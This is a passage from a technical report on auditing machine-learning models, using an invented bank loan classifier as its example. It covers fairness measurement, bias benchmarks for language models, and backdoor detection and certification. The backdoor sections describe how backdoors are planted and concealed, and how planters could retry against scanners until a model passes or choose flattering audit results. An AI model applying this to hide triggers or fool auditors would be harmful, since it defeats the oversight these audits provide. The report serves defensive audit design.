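Equalized odds needs more data, because it splits each group by outcome. If 40 of the 400 women defaulted and the model approved 30% of them, that rate alone would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The bank also has no outcomes to compare for refused applicants, because it sees repayment only on the loans it makes.

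Comparing many groups creates the opposite problem, because the largest gap among them partly reflects chance. Suppose a model approves 60% of every group in the long run, and the audit set has ten ethnic groups of 200 people each. The highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 11 points on average, though the true gap is zero. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that ignoring estimation error causes both false alarms and missed harms.

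A claim should therefore have three possible results. It passes if the whole interval lies below the threshold, fails if the whole interval lies above it, and is otherwise unresolved. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends marking a group as unresolved when it is too small to certify, and publishing its raw gap, interval and size along with the smallest gap the test could have detected. If someone suspects harm to such a group, the paper suggests using other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the decision procedure works.

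### Retraining the same model

A narrow interval for the fairness gap applies to only one trained model. Training involves chance, so a second run of the same program on the same data can produce a model with a different gap.

To find out where this variation comes from, Ganesh and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000, using census records for 195,665 people. They measured the average odds gap between men and women. Each network started from random weights and went through the training data 300 times, reshuffled each time. They trained 50 networks with both the starting weights and the order varying, 50 with only the weights varying, and 50 with only the order varying.

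The order of the data caused nearly all of the variation. Varying only the order produced about as wide a range of fairness gaps as varying both the order and the starting weights, while varying only the starting weights produced a much narrower range. When two runs shared the same order, their gaps rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 when they shared only their starting weights. Overall performance varied far less than fairness, and the pattern recurred in two other datasets.

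Predictions were least stable for under-represented people. High-earning women were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, and the share of them whose predictions changed during the later part of training was almost twice that of any other group. Predictions for such small groups strongly affect a fairness metric that compares error rates but barely affect overall accuracy.

The data a network sees last in training have the most influence. Ganesh and colleagues reordered the same records for one final pass and could narrow the fairness gap about as well as established methods for reducing bias, or widen it, with little effect on overall performance. A provenance record that lists only the dataset's digest would not reveal the new order, because the dataset is unchanged.

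In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a modern speech recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, the share of words it got wrong differed by up to 4.68 percentage points between runs, while the 95% sampling interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. On standard held-out recordings the six runs differed by 0.04 points, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the difference between them for Black speakers.

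A larger audit set does not reduce this variation. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the sampling interval became nine times narrower, but the spread between runs hardly changed. More than doubling the training data and making it more varied did reduce the spread on most measures.

If the loan classifier with a given digest has a gap of 8 points, that measurement remains correct even if a sister model has a gap of 12. But the bank cannot apply the result to a retrained classifier, even one built from identical data and code. The provider has to measure the new model or report how much the gap varies between runs. Ganesh and colleagues found that, for their networks, a single run was enough to estimate that variation, because the gaps of copies saved during the later part of the run had nearly the same distribution as the gaps of separately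 trained models.

A provider can also train many models and keep the fairest. This is legitimate, but if the provider uses the audit set to choose, the chosen model's fairness score is partly luck, and the provider should measure the model again on new data.

### Group labels

Mistakes in recorded sex or ethnicity usually make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose that in the audit set above, the records wrongly list 10% of the men as women and 10% of the women as men, regardless of the model's decisions. The group recorded as women then contains 360 women and 160 men, and the measured gap falls from 8 points to 5.3. Errors related to the model's decisions could widen or narrow the measured gap.

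Missing gender labels make the approval rate for women uncertain. If 40 more women left the gender question blank and the provider dropped their records, the approval rate for all 440 women could be anywhere from 47% to 56%. A larger audit set with the same proportion of blanks would not narrow that range.

The choice of categories can also determine whether a model passes a fairness test. Zhang and Chu used a language model with four billion parameters to score Californian mortgage applications, and set a 5-point limit on the equalized odds gap. The model failed the test by sex because its false positive rates differed between women's applications and joint ones, in which the applicant and co-applicant were of different sexes. It passed when they compared only men and women.

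### The decision cut-off

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which to approve an applicant. Moving the cut-off changes the approval and error rates, so it can change the fairness verdict without any change to the model file.

In another of Zhang and Chu's tests, a language model with 24 billion parameters predicted which people in a census survey had jobs. They ran it at full 32-bit precision and then in a common 8-bit format, using the same cut-off. The 8-bit version selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its demographic parity gap between men and women was 4.2 points instead of 5.7, so it passed a 5-point limit that the 32-bit version failed. Most of the apparent improvement came from selecting more people. When they adjusted the cut-off so that both versions selected the same number, the 8-bit version had a gap of 5.4 points and failed.

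A cut-off that selects almost no one can make the parity gap almost meaningless. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the four-billion-parameter model selected only 0.094% of people in the employment task, although 45% of them had jobs. If a lender approves 0.2% of men and 0.1% of women, the gap is only 0.1 percentage points, but men are twice as likely to get a loan. The ratio of the two approval rates would show this disparity. The four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline, treats a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The loan classifier would pass this rule, since 52% is about 87% of 60%.

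A sampling interval that includes the limit is also a sign that a small technical change to the model may reverse the verdict. Across 60 pass-or-fail tests of the smaller models, Zhang and Chu found that low-precision versions changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the limit, and none of the other 43. They made this comparison after seeing the results, and at a different cut-off an 8-bit version reversed a verdict whose interval excluded the limit. An interval that excludes the limit is therefore reassuring, but it does not replace a test of the version in use.

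### When the population changes

An audit set that over-represents some kinds of people can give the wrong verdict even before the population changes. Zhang and Chu found that weighting their census records to match California's population changed 4 of 96 verdicts.

Chen and colleagues derived bounds on how far fairness can drift if the population changes only in one of two ways. In a label shift, the share of people who would repay changes, but repayers and defaulters each look the same as before. Equalized odds then does not change. Each group can widen the demographic parity gap by at most the change in its base rate multiplied by the difference between its true and false positive rates. If that difference is 0.5 for both groups and each base rate may move by 4 points, each group can add up to 2 points, so the loan classifier's gap could grow from 8 points to 12.

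In a covariate shift, the mix of applicants changes, but applicants with the same details are as likely to repay as before. For each kind of applicant, let ω be its share of the group in deployment divided by its share of the group in the audit set. The parity gap can then grow by at most the sum over groups of √(β(1 − β) × Var(ω)), where β is the group's approval rate and Var(ω) is the variance of ω across the audit set. If ω typically differs from 1 by a tenth, the variance is 0.01, and the bound for the loan classifier rises by almost 10 points, from 8 to 18, which would seldom be tight enough to support a useful claim.

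Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on US census data from 2014 to 2018. When they reused a 2014 model in the same state in 2018, the label-shift bound was higher than the actual change in the parity gap, as it should be, and of the right order of magnitude. When they moved models between states, the parity bound was useful only for some cut-offs. Neither kind of shift described the real changes exactly.

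*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) computes the worst gap over every population within a chosen distance of the audit set. In the simplest version, each applicant's details may change by at most δ, so only applicants within δ of the model's decision boundary can receive a different decision. The worst gap is therefore at most the measured gap plus the share of applicants within δ of the boundary divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If 2% of applicants are that close and women are 20% of applicants, the worst gap is at most 0.02/0.20, or 10 percentage points, above the measured gap. If women were half of applicants, it would be at most 4 points above.

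This guarantee assumes that the recorded groups and outcomes are correct and that their proportions stay the same. It also assumes that the model does not use sex as an input and that applicants do not cluster at the boundary. In 10,000 trials on applications for home-equity credit, Ehyaei and colleagues found that the worst-case figure usually exceeded the true gap, as it should. Someone still has to choose δ by judging how far the population might move, because the mathematics cannot determine it. A recession that changed repayment rates would violate the assumption that the proportions stay the same.

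### Bias benchmarks for language models

A bias benchmark for a language model is usually a set of questions about stereotypes, scored by counting the biased answers. The score depends on how the tester asks the questions.

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, using five wordings with the same meaning. In 17.1% of cases, the model's answer changed at least once. Some of this was randomness. In a matched comparison, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings and in 6.3% when the same wording was repeated three times. Each model's overall bias score varied by 5 to 14 points between wordings, so the choice of wording could easily determine whether a model met a fixed limit.

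Rankings were more stable than scores when only the wording changed. Four of the five wordings put the eight models in nearly the same order as the combined results. Changing the kind of task disrupted the rankings more. When Gan and colleagues recast the same statements in the style of four benchmarks, 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places at least once.

Spreading the same number of questions over more wordings makes the measurement more accurate. Gan and colleagues took the average over 360 prompts as their reference and then simulated smaller audits of 200 answers per model. Audits that used a single prompt were off by 10.6 points on average, compared with 1.9 for audits that drew questions at random from all the prompts. The choice of paraphrases also matters. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that controlled types of rewording exposed sensitivities that unguided paraphrasing missed.

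Whether a test presents people one at a time or in pairs can change the result even more. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models either to judge one person or to choose between two, in situations that gave no relevant reason to prefer either. On a test that offers people advantages, Llama 3.1 70B showed no measurable gap between men and women when it judged them one at a time, but favoured women by 77 percentage points when it had to choose. The difference disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the question. A bank that audits a model on single applications therefore has little evidence about how the model would rank two applicants against each other.

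Results also change between model versions, sometimes for the worse. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) followed five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and found that bias often rebounded in the later ones. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found that explicit bias fell over four generations of GPT models, while implicit bias, which appears in a model's decisions, persisted or grew.

Results for a single named version can change too. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. GPT-4.1 gave significantly different results in September 2025 and September 2026, even though the dated model name and the prompts were the same. Its preference for graduates of elite universities shrank by about a fifth. The cause is unknown, and the 2025 test did not record which model the provider's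 server reported using. The other three models in the 2025 audit were no longer available in the same way a year later. Their replacements also favoured elite graduates, but to different degrees.

Facchini found this preference in every model at every date, so the direction of a bias may be more stable than its size. But university education is not a protected characteristic, and the result may not extend to sex or ethnicity. An attestation that a bias score is below a limit depends on the size of the bias, which is less stable than its direction.

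### What a fairness claim must state

A fairness claim needs the fields below, in addition to the digests and signature that every property claim needs. The example entries come from the invented audit of the loan classifier.

| Field | Entry for the loan classifier |
|---|---|
| Metric and formula | Demographic parity gap: absolute difference between men's and women's approval rates |
| Threshold and rule | Below 10 points; passes only if the whole 95% interval is below 10 |
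| Groups and labels | Men and women, as stated on the application; number of blanks and how the provider treated them; treatment of joint applications |
| Decision | The score needed for approval, and the numerical precision of the model |
| Population | Where and when the applications came from, how the provider sampled them, and any weights |
| Outcomes | Not needed for this metric; for equalized odds or calibration, the definition of default and the treatment of refused applicants |
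| Result | 960 of 1,600 men and 208 of 400 women approved; gap of 8 points, interval 2.5 to 13.5; unresolved |
| Scope | This model only; any bound for a changed population, with its assumptions |

For a language model, the claim also needs the full set of prompts, the type of task, the number of repeated calls, the sampling settings, and the version and date. It should state whether the model judged people one at a time or chose between them.

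Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor, rather than the provider under audit, choose the groups, weights, tests and numerical settings before anyone scores the model. With four metrics, three ways of defining the groups and five plausible cut-offs, a provider that chooses afterwards has 60 results to pick from and can sign the most flattering one without stating anything false.

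## Backdoor resistance: what scans and training records can show

Tests on ordinary loan applications can measure robustness and fairness, but they will almost never reveal a backdoor. A backdoor is activated by a trigger, a feature that its planter puts in the input, and past applications are unlikely to contain one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank's loan classifier. A dishonest provider delivers an accurate model, then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change the last digits of the requested loan amount so that the model approves the loan.

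A provider that calls its model free of backdoors could mean any of three things:

| Claim | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scan: a named scanner found nothing | Backdoors like those the scanner catches in tests, at the rate it catches them | Other kinds of backdoor, and any that the planter adjusted until the scanner missed it |
| Poisoning certificate: the training method tolerates up to k altered examples | A change in a given decision caused by someone who altered k or fewer training examples | Larger alterations, and anything the trainer did outside the method |
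| Controlled training: the provider used the listed data and procedure | Tampering with the steps that the record covers | Harmful examples already in the listed data, and steps missing from the record |

The most useful claim depends on whom the bank distrusts. A poisoning certificate protects against outsiders who slip false records into the training data, but not against the provider. A training record constrains the provider, if someone the bank trusts checked each step. A scan could detect a backdoor planted by either, and the bank can run one itself if it has the model's files.

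### How scanners work

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model file. In many image classifiers, a backdoor has to push every kind of image towards one class, which leaves unusually large weights leading to that class. A scanner can add up the final-layer weights for each class and look for an outlier. Other methods use many such statistics, taken from models known to be clean or backdoored, to train a second classifier. Scanning a model is then quick, but someone has to build the collection of labelled models first.

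In trigger inversion, the scanner picks a target class and adjusts a small pattern until adding it to almost any input makes the model output that class. If a small pattern works reliably, it may be a planted trigger. The search takes much more computation than weight analysis, and it assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same.

Clean models also react to such patterns, because they learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. False alarms are hard to avoid in object detectors, where natural patterns can work more than 50% of the time and the planted triggers that a search recovers often work only 50% to 70% of the time.

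### Measured performance

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested scanners on models in which its organizers had planted backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives most results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect scanner gets 1.0 and guessing gets 0.5.

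Scan results depended heavily on the test models. One form of weight analysis scored 0.96 on a set of object detectors with two designs and a single dataset, but only 0.52 on a more varied set. Another scanner scored 0.93 on the more varied set.

For language models, there are too many possible triggers to search. One TrojAI team developed BAIT, which looks for the planted reply instead. A model trained to give a fixed reply when triggered also tends to complete that reply when given its first word, even after an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the opening and checks whether the model is highly likely to continue it the same way after many unrelated prompts.

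BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Five search methods adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. BAIT's developers fine-tuned 113 of the models, including three closed OpenAI models, and the other 12 came from TrojAI. The planted replies were short fixed texts, so the result doesn't show whether BAIT can detect backdoors without a fixed reply, such as one that makes a model write insecure code. BAIT would also be no use on a loan classifier whose only outputs are "approve" and "refuse".

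BAIT scored a perfect 1.0 on the 12 TrojAI models, which *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as six clean models and six with triggers. Such a small test leaves wide uncertainty. A scanner that catches only 61% of models with triggers in the long run would still catch all six about 5% of the time.

### Would a real adversary build such models?

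TrojAI's organizers admitted a backdoored language model to that test only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. A real attacker might accept a much lower rate, for example if they can try a trigger many times. Testers took four scanners that had perfect scores and ran them on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that the results varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors do not always escape detection, however. In an earlier round with question-answering models, they reduced ROC-AUC by a median of less than 0.05.

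A planter can also make a backdoor harder to detect by varying where the planted reply appears. In another TrojAI experiment, testers trained simple detectors to recognize from a language model's internal activations when a backdoor was active. The detectors averaged 0.998 when the reply always came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The testers trained the detectors on known triggers, which a bank could not do.

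TrojAI's scanners were also very sensitive to how the organizers had trained the models, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Many early rounds used simple attacks, and the programme did not cover language models above about seven billion parameters. These results are therefore good evidence about known, fairly simple backdoors in models similar to the test models, but much weaker evidence about backdoors planted by a provider that has read the same research.

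### Comparison with a base model

Many providers adapt a public base model, so an auditor can compare the adapted model with the original. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests methods that compare the two models' weights, internal activations or output probabilities. Each method turns the differences into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

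Researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and tested 12 settings. In six of them, they had also trained the model to behave like the base model on prompts without the trigger. The best method, which compares weights, ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

The extra training hid backdoors from the methods that compare activations or outputs, but barely affected the best weight method. Other changes, such as reordering the network's neurons, hid backdoors from the weight methods but not from the rest. Since no single method resisted both kinds of evasion, an auditor could use several, but a planter who expected this could try to combine the evasions.

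Petrowitsch and colleagues knew the trigger word in advance, so their score can be used to compare methods but not to detect backdoors. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One trigger-search method ranked the triggers just as high in a control model as in a backdoored one. A highly ranked unusual word may therefore be only a word the model learned to recognize, and an auditor still has to check whether it activates a backdoor.

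Providers often distribute a change to a language model as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works alongside the base model. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) screens the prompts sent to an adapter instead of judging the adapter itself. It first runs ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of the adapter's connection points whose activity varies least. It then rejects any prompt that causes unusually large spikes at those points, concentrated on a few words. On 75 adapters from a standard benchmark, it rejected 98.49% of prompts containing a trigger and wrongly rejected a small share of clean ones.

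This result supports a claim about the adapter and filter together, so the claim no longer applies if the bank deploys the adapter without the filter. The claim also depends on the benchmark's triggers, which may not resemble those of an attacker who has studied the filter.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose 1% of models on the market have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, the scanner would flag 95 of the 100 with a backdoor and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged models, or 16%, would have a backdoor, so if a bank rejected every flagged model, most of the models it rejected would be clean.

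A clean result looks much more useful. Of the 9,410 models that pass, five have a backdoor, so passing the scan apparently lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900.

This calculation assumes that planters cannot test their models against the scanner. If they can, they will keep changing a model until it passes, and the 95% detection rate will no longer apply to what they release. Even a planter who doesn't know how the scanner works could succeed by trial and error. If each new version had an independent 5% chance of escaping detection, 60 attempts would give a 95% chance that at least one passes.

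| Planters who can test against the scanner | Backdoored models that pass, out of 100 | Share of passing models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.05% |
| Half | about 53 | 0.56% |
| All | 100 | 1.05% |

If everyone who plants a backdoor can test the model against the scanner before releasing it, a model that passes is slightly more likely to have a backdoor than one nobody has scanned, because the only models the scanner rejects are clean ones it flags by mistake.

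Attestation can make this problem worse. If the provider has the scanner named in the claim, it can privately scan models until one passes, then repeat the scan for the signed result. The bank could instead wait until the provider has committed to a model, then use a scanner the provider does not have. Each rejection would still give the provider some information about that scanner.

A signed scan result should include the scanner's version and settings, the raw score, and the threshold. It should also give the scanner's detection and false-alarm rates, with confidence intervals, and the kinds of model and backdoor used to measure them. It should state whether the provider had access to the scanner beforehand.

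### Certificates against poisoned data

A poisoning certificate bounds how much an attacker can achieve by altering training examples, whatever trigger the attacker chooses, so it does not depend on recognizing a backdoor.

One way to obtain such a certificate is to split the data and take a vote. Suppose the provider has 50,000 past loans, each with a permanent record number. It uses these numbers to divide the loans into 100 groups of 500 and trains a separate classifier on each group. The classifiers then vote on each new application, and the majority decides.

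Altering one record changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. Let A be the number of votes for the winning decision and B the number for the other. An attacker who alters k records can at worst move k votes from the winner to the loser. The decision stays the same as long as A − k > B + k, which rearranges to:

k < (A − B)/2

If 80 classifiers vote to approve and 20 to refuse, a margin of 60, the decision survives any 29 altered records because the vote would still be at least 51 to 49. Altering 30 records could produce a tie.

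The proof requires each group's training to be independent of the others and to use a random seed fixed in advance, so that an unaltered group always produces the same classifier. If all 100 classifiers start from the same pretrained model, an attacker who poisoned that model could change every vote. If the rule for forming groups depends on a record's contents, an edited record can leave one group and join another, changing two votes, and the number of tolerated edits falls from 29 to 14.

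Twenty-nine records are less than 0.06% of 50,000, and even a unanimous vote of 100 classifiers tolerates only 49. Using more groups would raise that limit, but each classifier would learn from fewer loans and probably be less accurate.

The provider can report the share of an audit set decided correctly by a margin greater than 2k. But the audit set is unlikely to contain triggers, and an application with a trigger may have a much narrower margin, so the bank should check the margin on every new application. If the vote is 80 to 20, training on the original data would have led to the same decision, provided nobody altered more than 29 records. The decision could still be wrong for other reasons.

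The certificate does not cover a dishonest trainer, who can alter more than k records. The trainer can alter every group, replace the classifiers after training, or change the program that counts the votes. The proof applies only if the provider followed the procedure, so the bank also needs evidence that it did.

If the bank can establish that an attacker could only alter data, a backdoor's trigger rule also becomes easier to recover. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that when a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of training examples, its trigger rule cannot stay secret the way a cryptographic key can. A training program that teaches a model to recognize triggers from labelled examples is also a method for learning the rule, so an investigator with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule by running the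 same program.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and neither did better than chance when it was too hard to learn. The bank would need examples of inputs with triggers, which it might obtain only after an incident, so the result helps more with investigating a backdoor than with detecting one. The result does not apply to an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training.

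### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results about an attacker with that greater control. One is that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a dishonest provider can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Testing the model's answers therefore cannot reveal the backdoor. Examining the model's internal structure might still reveal that the provider has added something, because the proof does not guarantee that the addition is hidden there.

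The other result holds even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. It covers certain networks with one hidden layer, built on randomly chosen features. The provider runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and plants the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. No efficient program can distinguish the backdoored networks from honestly trained ones unless it can also solve problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

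For these networks, the theorem also limits robustness certificates. In a backdoored network, a small change to any input can flip the decision, so a sound verification tool cannot certify any input as robust to changes of that size. If an efficient tool could often certify inputs for honest networks, running it would tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. An efficient, sound tool must therefore fail to certify nearly all inputs for the honest networks too.

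Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks and to auditors with unlimited computing power. Their theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer combines n inputs into a smaller number m of outputs, using random weights drawn from a bell curve that training never changes.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so that close inputs to them give close outputs and distant inputs give distant outputs.
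- The network's inputs are whole numbers in a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

For such networks, honest and backdoored training produce nearly the same distribution of complete models, including every weight. The theorem bounds the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the most that any test's probability of raising an alarm can differ between honest and backdoored models. This distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At a distance of 0.1, an auditor given an honest or a backdoored model with equal probability could identify it correctly at most 55% of the time.

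This backdoor lets whoever holds its key take any input and produce a distant one to which the network gives almost the same output, whereas most backdoors let a small change to the input cause a large change in the output. A system meant to notice differences between images could therefore treat a heavily altered image as unchanged. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair. In small tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, using the key produced pairs whose outputs were hundreds of millions of times closer together than the best that three other algorithms found.

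Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, by contrast, people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. So although the backdoor is well hidden, it gives its owner no advantage.

The 2026 theorem does not cover a loan classifier that reduces many numbers to one score, because the classifier's later layers do not preserve distances. For the same reason, Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on a network that turns clothing images into lists of numbers, rather than on one that classifies them. That network's first layer reduced 784 inputs to 256, for which √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little concealment at that size. The team has not yet calculated exact distances for practical networks. The very strong backdoors in its small tests also fall outside the range in which the theorem guarantees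 concealment, although the team thinks detecting them may still be infeasible.

Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions either. A 2024 construction by Bogdanov and colleagues covers some language models, but only if the versions without a backdoor also contain deliberately scrambled circuits. The theorems rule out a scanner that works for every kind of network, but they do not prove that backdoors in today's chatbots are undetectable.

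### Where the random numbers came from

For the networks covered by the two white-box theorems, inspecting the weights cannot show that a model has no backdoor, so the evidence has to come from how the provider made the model. A record of the data and training program is not enough, because the provider can use both exactly as agreed and tamper only with the random numbers. Even a proof of training, which shows that a stated program produced the model from stated data, does not rule out this tampering unless it also covers the random numbers.

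Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest three solutions. The bank could supply the random numbers, the provider could prove that it generated them properly, or several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest.

The bank and the provider can also generate a seed together using a commitment:

1. The two sides fix the data, the training program and a public program that expands a seed into random numbers.
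2. The provider picks a random number and commits to it.
3. The bank sends a random number of its own.
4. The provider reveals its number, and the two sides combine both numbers into the seed.

Neither the provider nor the bank controls the seed, because each chose its number without knowing the other's. The record should list every abandoned run, because otherwise the provider might keep restarting until it got a seed it liked.

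If training leaves the first layer unchanged, as the 2026 theorem requires, the bank can check that layer with little computation by regenerating it from the seed and comparing it with the delivered weights. If training changes every layer, the initial weights no longer appear in the finished model, and the bank needs evidence about the whole training run. An agreed seed can also fix the order of the training data. Ganesh and colleagues found that this order could shift a model's fairness gap.

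Agreeing on the random numbers does not remove poisoned examples from the data. It also helps less when the bank relies on the provider's expertise to choose the data, the network's design and the training program, because the provider can then follow its own plan exactly and still deliver a backdoored model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues regard this as a considerably harder problem and leave it open.

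### Neutralizing a backdoor without finding it

If the bank can prevent any backdoor from working, it may not need to know whether a model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without detecting them first.

Their approach comes from an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program does addition and subtraction on a fixed range of whole numbers, wrapping around at the end like a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each computation has a 15% chance of error, so all three are correct at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

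A similar method works for a model if the quantity it predicts has a simple structure. Suppose the correct loan score is close to a weighted sum of the application's fields. The bank can then calculate an applicant's score from the model's answers on related random applications, each of which looks ordinary on its own. A provider gains little by rigging the model's answer for that applicant, because the bank does not rely on it.

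Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that this works when the true values are close to a weighted sum or a polynomial. For another class of problems, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce a clean replacement for the whole model. Their proofs assume only properties of the supplied model that the bank can check, such as its average accuracy. The proofs also require the pattern being predicted to be simple, and the pattern of loan repayment may not be. If it is, the bank could train a simple model itself, so the method is useful only when it takes less work than that. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work for real models.

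Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, can neutralize some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that input changes much smaller than the noise have little effect on the smoothed output. The bank therefore needs to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. A provider that knows the noise level can plant a trigger that makes a change larger than the noise.

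Smoothing also fails when a malicious trainer builds a secret list of favoured applicants into the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that such a trainer can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one. The noisy copies of a favoured application would then all get the same wrong answer, and the model's overall accuracy would not noticeably change.

More practical methods retrain the model on clean data or remove suspicious neurons. TrojAI scored these methods by multiplying the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate by the share of ordinary accuracy that remained. If a method cuts a trigger's success rate from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 88%, the score is (90/95) × (88/90), or about 0.93.

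Nobody can calculate this score for the bank's own model without knowing the backdoor's trigger. A high score on test models is evidence about the cleaning method, and Reese and colleagues warn that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is completely clean. Further training may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a provider can build a network whose weights do not change under the standard training method.

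A claim that the provider has neutralized possible backdoors should therefore specify the method, the kinds of backdoor it covers and the assumptions behind any proof. If the method changes how the bank queries the model, the claim must also identify the querying program.

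## Why the audit data must be fresh

Measurements of accuracy, fairness and robustness all use an audit set, and they can become meaningless if the provider sees that set before it has finished the model. Suppose the provider claims that the loan classifier, h, correctly predicts repayment for at least 90% of applicants. This could mean either of two things:

- The fixed-set claim, f(h, S) = 1, means that h is wrong about at most 10% of the people in a particular audit set S.
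- The population claim, F(h) = 1, means that h has at most a 10% chance of being wrong about a new applicant drawn at random from the population.

A zero-knowledge proof or a TEE report can establish the fixed-set claim. The bank needs the population claim, because it will use the classifier on people who are not in S. The fixed-set claim does not imply the population claim. A model that had memorized the right answers for S would make no errors on S but could make any number of errors on other people.

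### What a random sample guarantees

If the provider fixes the model before the auditor draws a random audit set, the two claims are closely linked. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that accuracy on n independent samples differs from the true accuracy by δ or more:

Pr(|measured − true| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

For a margin of 2 points and 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600. A margin of 1 point needs four times as many samples. The inequality holds for any model and any population. The more common normal approximation would need at most 2,400 samples for the 2-point margin, but its confidence level is only approximate.

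The inequality applies to a fixed model and a random sample, so it does not hold if the provider chose the model after seeing the sample. Suppose the provider prepares 1,000 models in advance and submits the one that does best on the audit set. Each model has up to a 5% chance of a misleading score, so at least one model may well get a misleading score. To keep the total risk at 5%, the auditor must allow each model only a 0.005% chance, which takes about 13,200 samples. If the provider instead builds a model around the audit set, and the model is large enough to memorize it, the guarantee fails however large the sample is.

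The same reasoning applies to fairness gaps. If the measured approval rates for men and women are each within 1 point of their true values, the measured gap is within 2 points of its true value. Estimating the gap this closely with 95% confidence takes about 21,900 people in each group under the version of the inequality that Luck and colleagues derived for demographic parity, or at most 4,800 under the normal approximation.

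Robust accuracy can be estimated in the same way as ordinary accuracy, because each input either passes or fails the robustness test. About 4,600 fresh inputs are enough to estimate it within 2 percentage points. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) extends the same approach to calibration and to the harmlessness of a chatbot's replies.

### Audits with known data

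In a July 2026 paper, Luck and colleagues used a model that scored over 99% in an audit but under 30% on fresh samples, so it satisfied the fixed-set claim but not the population claim. They also passed fairness audits with models that were unfair on new data. Knowing only part of the audit set could be enough to do this.

They then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly exposed. In three of these, the provider supplies the data behind the claim. The papers on the other three do not specify when the provider sees the audit set, and suggest using public datasets, which a provider would already know.

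The remaining three schemes avoid the problem. One makes the provider commit to its model before the customer reveals the test data, another checks the model on customers' real queries, and the third issues a separate fairness certificate for each customer. But the proofs cover only the data the schemes checked, and nobody has yet worked out what those proofs imply about the population.

### Commit, then sample, then prove

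Luck and colleagues propose a definition of a secure audit with four requirements:

- Completeness: a provider whose model has the property almost always passes.
- Binding: the provider cannot change the model after committing to it.
- Zero knowledge: the audit reveals nothing about the model except that it has the property.
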